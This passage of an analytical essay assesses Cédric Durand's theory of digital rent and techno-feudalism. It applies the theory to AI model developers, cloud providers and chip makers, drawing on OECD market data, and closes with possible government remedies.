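Durand interprets the missing assets differently. He thinks large cash holdings suggest that firms lack opportunities to invest, and large stocks of intangible assets suggest that they grow by buying other firms. His interpretation has some merit, because the price of an acquisition can hide rent. A fertile field costs more than a poor one, so its buyer may earn only an ordinary return on the purchase price. Similarly, a company that pays $5 billion for a business with captive customers will record an asset of about $5 billion. Its return on that asset may look normal even though the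 customers are still paying monopoly prices.

David Autor and his co-authors, whose work Durand cites as evidence of concentration, offer a more benign explanation for much of it: "superstar" firms are more productive than their competitors and therefore win more sales. These firms pay out a smaller part of their income in wages, so labour's share of national income falls as they expand. This explanation and Rikap's account of monopoly may both apply to the same firm at different times. The firm gets ahead because it is more productive, then stays ahead because others can't learn what it knows. We can't tell from profit figures alone when a firm's advantage has shifted from productivity to monopoly.

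Céline Baud and Durand compared Carrefour, Amazon and Walmart between 1996 and 2019. As Durand summarises the results, going digital kept Walmart profitable even though it invested less, and Amazon opened its services to outside sellers to make better use of its fixed costs. He sees both as income from control replacing profit from production and sales. Yet a retailer that uses its information system to get more out of its existing shops is becoming more efficient, and spreading fixed costs over more sales is one of the oldest ways to make a profit. To tell whether this is rent, one would need to know what happened to suppliers' margins and sellers' fees. Amazon is also a poor example of profit without investment now, since it plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, more than any of the other three.

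### Stagnation and the AI boom

In December 2025 Durand accused Morozov of looking only at technology companies and ignoring the economy around them. In Durand's combined data for the euro area, the United Kingdom and the United States, private net investment (new fixed capital minus what wears out) collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis and had not recovered by 2024. Productivity growth had been declining since the mid-1990s. Durand argues that digital companies' charges make other businesses less profitable, so they invest less and the economy stagnates.

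The timing fits only part of this argument. Productivity growth began to slow before Google existed, and Durand's figures from 2022 show investment in the rich countries declining as a share of GDP over half a century. Digital rent may have made the stagnation worse, but it can't have started it. In 2022 Durand had described stagnation as a reason firms turn to monopoly and political favours, which fits the timing better. He says the decline is enough to invalidate Morozov's thesis, but it can't be, because it has many other possible causes. He himself acknowledges that inequality, finance, international competition and government policy also matter.

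American figures for 2026 make the claim of stagnation harder to defend. Axios reported in November that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and that the government had raised its estimate partly because of business investment in AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found output per hour 2.1% higher than a year before. That is not a continuing collapse in productivity, but it was at the low end of the range for the past two years, so AI had not yet produced a surge.

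Durand could answer in two ways. First, his series subtracts depreciation, and AI chips become obsolete much faster than buildings or railway track, so net investment has probably risen less than total spending. Second, a boom in the United States would be consistent with his view that countries without digital industries are becoming economically dependent. The damage would then appear among customers in Europe, while the data centres were built in the United States. Showing this would require separate figures for each region, but his series combines them.

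Labour's falling share of income seems to support Durand more clearly, but it has other possible explanations. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits came to 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. In 2022 Durand had already pointed to labour's declining share and to the rise in the top 1%'s share of income in North America, from 10.8% in 1980 to 19.4% in 2020. But Marx would also expect the wage share to fall if ordinary exploitation became harsher, and Autor and his co-authors would expect it to fall as superstar firms grew. Rent that employers pay to cloud and software companies would mainly affect how profits are divided between companies.

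## What does the argument imply for the firms that build AI models?

Durand's published remarks on AI begin in 2019, when he and Milberg mentioned Megvii, a Chinese company that makes face-recognition software and had access to about a billion identity records. A rival might hire equally good engineers, but it would struggle to obtain that many records.

By 2022 Durand was paying more attention to hardware, arguing that no company can dominate knowledge without securing the physical infrastructure behind it. He called cloud computing the "holy of holies" of intellectual monopoly. He also thought profits in the data business depend less on sales or mark-ups than on how much of social life a company controls.

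In December 2025 Durand described the AI boom as a race for data centres, satellite networks and marketplaces for cloud services, which he called "the equipment of capture". Most data end up in this equipment, so its owners can coordinate a lot of other people's activity and charge for it. He quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who attributed Google's reach among consumers and companies to its "full stack integrated approach". The stack is the set of layers that make up a digital service, from chips and data centres to the program a user sees.

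Durand also drew on the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel, who wrote in the 1970s that all production increasingly depends on the accumulated scientific work of society, while private owners keep control of it. Mandel hoped this would lead to socialism. Durand thinks generative AI is confirming Mandel's forecast that intellectual work would be automated, but fears that people will lose control of their work and then of the rest of their lives.

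Durand and Gaia Valenti (2026) begin *La bulle et le contrôle* with the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who imagined in 1966 that the whole text of human discourse might one day become accessible. They think AI has made this happen. Everyone helps to write the text, and AI finds combinations in it that people cannot reach, which has recently thrown mathematicians into confusion. Durand and Valenti call this a qualitative leap, but they reject the idea that a "superintelligence" will end history. They see behind the financial frenzy a project to transform capitalism radically.

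If everyone helped to write the text a model is trained on, the company that sells access to the model only partly made what it sells. Williams, who reviewed Durand's 2026 book, has a small complaint of this kind about Google's AI search, which uses the text of his website to answer readers' questions without sending them to the site. He compares this to a landowner riding up to claim his wheat.

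Rikap argues that a machine-learning algorithm gains value with use because it improves as it processes more data, unlike a lathe, which loses value as a factory uses it. She places Amazon, Microsoft and Google at the top of a pyramid. Below them are multinationals from other industries, which dominate smaller firms but depend on the three for cloud services. A company can also gain control over another without taking it over. Microsoft, for example, invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2019 and later gained an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model.

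### The four rents in model building

Durand and Milberg devised their four rents before chatbots were a large business, so applying them to model developers takes some interpretation.

Legal IP rent is the least straightforward. Copyright may protect a model's code, but the main asset is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A developer can keep the weights secret because customers can use the model without having a copy of them. Secrecy probably protects a developer better than patents would. Rikap notes that AI techniques are often obsolete by the time other firms can read the patents.

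Secrecy also lets a developer decide who may use its best model. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, warns that selective access could favour companies that are already large in cloud services, cybersecurity or finance. A developer may have good safety reasons for restricting a powerful model, but the customers it admits still gain an advantage over those it excludes.

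Data-driven innovation rent would come from users, whose questions and corrections show a developer where its model fails. Intangibles-differential rent would come from training, which the developer pays for before the first sale, like the design stage in Durand and Milberg's account.

Vertical natural monopoly rent goes to the firm that integrates the value chain, which in Apple's case is clearly Apple. In AI, chip makers supply cloud companies, which supply model developers, which in turn supply the businesses that build applications. Several of these firms could fill that role, but a developer that rents all its computing power is unlikely to.

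### A fixed cost that comes back

Durand and Milberg's cost argument applies best to companies that pay for a design once, serve extra customers cheaply and maintain their prices, but AI model developers have trouble with each of these.

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on training a model. Its ten million customers each pay $20 a month and cost $10 a month to serve, so it makes $100 million a month and recovers the training cost in 20 months. If a rival's better model forces the developer to train a replacement after ten months, the developer will have recovered only $1 billion. If the rival also forces it to charge $15 throughout those ten months, it will have recovered only $500 million.

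A larger customer base still helps. With twenty million customers at the original price, the developer would recover the whole $2 billion in ten months. But the next model requires another outlay, so the developer cannot rely on its early success to keep lowering its average cost.

Rikap's claim that algorithms gain value with use needs some qualification for the same reason. A developer's data and know-how may well become more valuable over the years, but any particular model loses most of its value once customers can get a better one for the same price.

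Serving customers is expensive too. *After AI*, an article in the British socialist journal New Left Review, reports that OpenAI was spending almost twice as much on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as it earned. An ordinary software company can supply another copy of its program for almost nothing, whereas every answer from a model uses electricity and time on expensive chips.

These chips also have to be replaced, unlike the land that earns Ricardo's landlord his rent. Nearly three-quarters of the investment in a data centre goes on computing equipment, mostly advanced chips, and *After AI* contrasts these chips with the fibre-optic cables and railways that earlier booms left behind. Lenders typically expect to refinance the whole balance of a data-centre loan after five to seven years, by which time the chips may be almost worthless.

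### Does model building tend towards monopoly?

If Durand and Milberg's reasoning about natural monopoly applies to AI models, high initial costs and feedback from data should limit the market to very few developers, but so far the number has grown. The OECD counts eight developers at what it calls the AI economic frontier, up from two about three years earlier. They include established technology giants and specialised newcomers, from the United States and China, and developers typically stay at the frontier for only a few months. The number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453.

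The frontier is the best performance available at each price, so a developer can reach it with a cheap, middling model as well as with the best one. Some of the eight developers at the frontier may therefore be unable to match the strongest model, and a customer who needs that level of performance may have only two or three to choose from. The OECD itself calls the market highly oligopolistic. Still, the rapid turnover at the frontier is hard to reconcile with a strong version of data-driven innovation rent. If users' data gave a decisive advantage, the developers with the most users should have kept their places.

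Prices have also moved against the developers. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Some firms could still be collecting rent, because a developer whose costs fell by 90% over the same period would have widened its margin.

A customer's bill can also rise when the price per unit of text falls, because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more text per task than chatbots do. If the price falls by 80% and an agent uses ten times as much text, the customer pays twice as much. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?*, a polemic from July 2026, reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in a single quarter after developers moved from flat rates to charging by use.

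Open-weight models, which anyone may run and adapt, put further pressure on prices, because when several companies can offer the same model, none can charge much more than it costs to run. The OECD says open development lowers the cost of entry and reduces dependence on a few suppliers, but that common standards can also strengthen whoever sets them.

Rikap gives an example of this from ordinary software, Microsoft's decision to open the code of its editor for programmers. By 2018 the project had 19,000 contributors, of whom only 7,700 were registered Microsoft employees. Outsiders improved the editor without pay, and more programmers became used to Microsoft's tools. An open-weight model could similarly benefit a cloud company, since people who get the model free still need somewhere to run it.

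Durand's defenders could reply, as *After AI* argues, that developers hold prices artificially low so that businesses come to depend on their models, and will raise prices once leaving costs too much. *After AI* cites an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that AI providers would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn 10% on the expected investment. That is roughly $35 a month from every iPhone user.

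This strategy is plausible, and firms that follow it could lose money now and still collect rent later. But it works only if customers can't leave, and some currently can. According to *Awaiting the Crash?*, Microsoft announced that it was replacing products from OpenAI and Anthropic with those of DeepSeek, a much cheaper Chinese developer. A small firm that has built its daily work around one model may find switching harder than Microsoft does. The OECD expects switching to become more difficult as businesses connect agents to more of their systems and buy security products to go with them.

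Investors evidently expect large profits. In July 2026, before either company had listed, *Awaiting the Crash?* put the expected market value of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $1 trillion each. These valuations don't show whether investors expect the profits to come from monopoly prices or just from a large number of customers.

### Which layer keeps the money?

A developer's customers may pay monopoly prices without the developer getting rich. For example, customers might pay a developer $100, and the developer might pay $80 of that to a cloud company. If the cloud company spends $60 on chips that cost $20 to design and make, and $20 on buildings and electricity, it only breaks even. The developer has $20 left for its staff and research, and the chip maker gains $40.

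Market shares are higher in chips and cloud computing than in models. According to research cited by the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips most often used for AI, in 2023. The same research gives the three biggest cloud companies 74% of the world market, somewhat more than Rikap's figure. Confrontations' *Artificial Intelligence is Leading Us Toward New Bipolar Geopolitics* (2025) gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google 69% of the European market. The worldwide figures predate most of the AI boom, so they are weak evidence of who has gained from it.

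*Awaiting the Crash?* puts Anthropic's commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $330 billion by 2029, and OpenAI's commitments to its suppliers at $852 billion by the end of 2030. Some of these are binding contracts and others are little more than intentions. Neither company had made a profit by July 2026, so on these figures money was flowing from investors through the developers to the owners of computing power.

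The cloud companies may not be keeping the rent either. *Awaiting the Crash?* cites a Financial Times estimate that, even on the most generous assumptions, every large cloud company except Amazon would earn a negative return on its investment between 2025 and 2030. For Oracle, a smaller and heavily indebted competitor, the estimated return was minus 35%. If the forecast is right, most of these companies are not collecting rent on their AI spending, though they may still collect it on older businesses such as search or office software.

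Chips look like the best candidate. They take years to develop, and customers who have written software for one maker's chips find it costly to switch. But chip makers also depend on AI developers. Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, and the money would in effect pay for some of Nvidia's own sales. In a deal known as Big Sky, two investment funds proposed to create a company that would lease $35 billion of Broadcom chips to Anthropic, with Broadcom guaranteeing $30 billion of the debt. Broadcom would hardly need to guarantee that debt if its customers could not do without its chips.

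The question is harder for a company that owns several layers. Google designs chips, trains models and runs both a cloud and a search engine, so it could sell a model at a loss and recover the money elsewhere. The OECD warns that integrated companies can favour their own products and bundle AI with existing ones even while model prices fall. This comes closest to what Durand means by equipment of capture, and for such companies the price of a model is a poor guide to rent. For now, an independent developer that rents its computing power seems to be in a position more like that of Apple's suppliers.

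### What could governments do?

The remedy depends on the layer. Weaker copyright would do little about secret model weights, because a developer can withhold them without legal protection. A government would have to require developers to publish or license them. Open data would help newcomers train models, but they would still need chips. Some data, such as Megvii's billion identity records, should stay closed even if publishing it would increase competition.

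Durand and Milberg prefer regulating natural monopolies to breaking them up. That approach fits chips and cloud services better than models, since a market with 47 developers isn't a natural monopoly yet. A regulator could require a cloud company to offer rival developers the same terms as its own developers. The OECD recommends making systems work together and examining acquisitions and partnerships that lock in users. It admits that timing is difficult, because early rules may discourage innovation and late ones may come after a few companies have entrenched themselves.

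Delamangue's example of the French national railway suggests that regulation can work. Rail is a standard example of a natural monopoly, yet the company lost its monopoly when the authorities let competitors use the network. He concludes that monopoly rent is temporary and depends on government decisions, and he faults the techno-feudal thesis for treating states as vassals of digital lords. Durand is less confident that governments will remain able to act. He warned in 2025 that political institutions would become irrelevant unless they moved quickly against the companies' monopoly of knowledge and coordination.

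A more ambitious remedy is public infrastructure. Durand points to *Reclaiming digital sovereignty*, a 2024 roadmap by Rikap and others for building a digital stack "for people and the planet". Europe's experience with Gaia-X, a cloud project launched in 2020, is not encouraging. Confrontations points out that its participants include Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Huawei, though one might have expected the project to offer some independence from these companies.

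Cost is a difficulty, but perhaps a smaller one than American budgets suggest. *Awaiting the Crash?* puts 2025 investment in AI at $57 billion in China and $443 billion in the United States, yet Chinese developers produced models nearly as good as American ones at much lower prices. A group of European governments could afford to invest on the Chinese scale.

Durand also uses China to argue that techno-feudalism isn't inevitable. The Chinese Communist Party heavily regulates technology companies and the social uses of their products, and remains in control of the companies. In the United States, he says, the Trump administration has removed obstacles for technology companies and let them into government. Senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, a company that analyses data for governments, have joined a military advisory body while keeping their jobs. The contrast supports his claim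 that politics matters. China is much less useful as a model for democratic planning, because the party that controls the companies can't be voted out and so isn't answerable to the people who use their products.

Durand ultimately wants democratic planning. According to his publisher's summary, reproduced in INDEP's *New Book by Cédric Durand on Cyber-Ecosocialism and Ecological Planning* (2026), society can redeploy digital technologies to emancipate people and tackle the ecological crisis. For AI, this would presumably mean that public bodies, rather than the highest bidders, decide which uses get scarce chips and electricity. Williams agrees with the aim but finds little detail in the book about what such a society would look like.

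The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* raises a serious objection to plans of this kind. It objects that socialists treat technologies such as railways, nuclear plants and language models as neutral tools that better institutions can take over and use for the common good. It criticises the economist Aaron Benanav, but the word "redeploy" invites the same criticism. For example, a model that a company has trained to keep people using a service would still do so after a ministry bought it.

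Durand has part of an answer. He wrote in 2022 that hidden criteria in the architecture of digital platforms bias the transactions they coordinate, so he evidently doesn't think the technology is neutral. But if the bias is in the architecture, a public owner would have to rebuild much of what it took over, which would take its own engineers, data and computing power.
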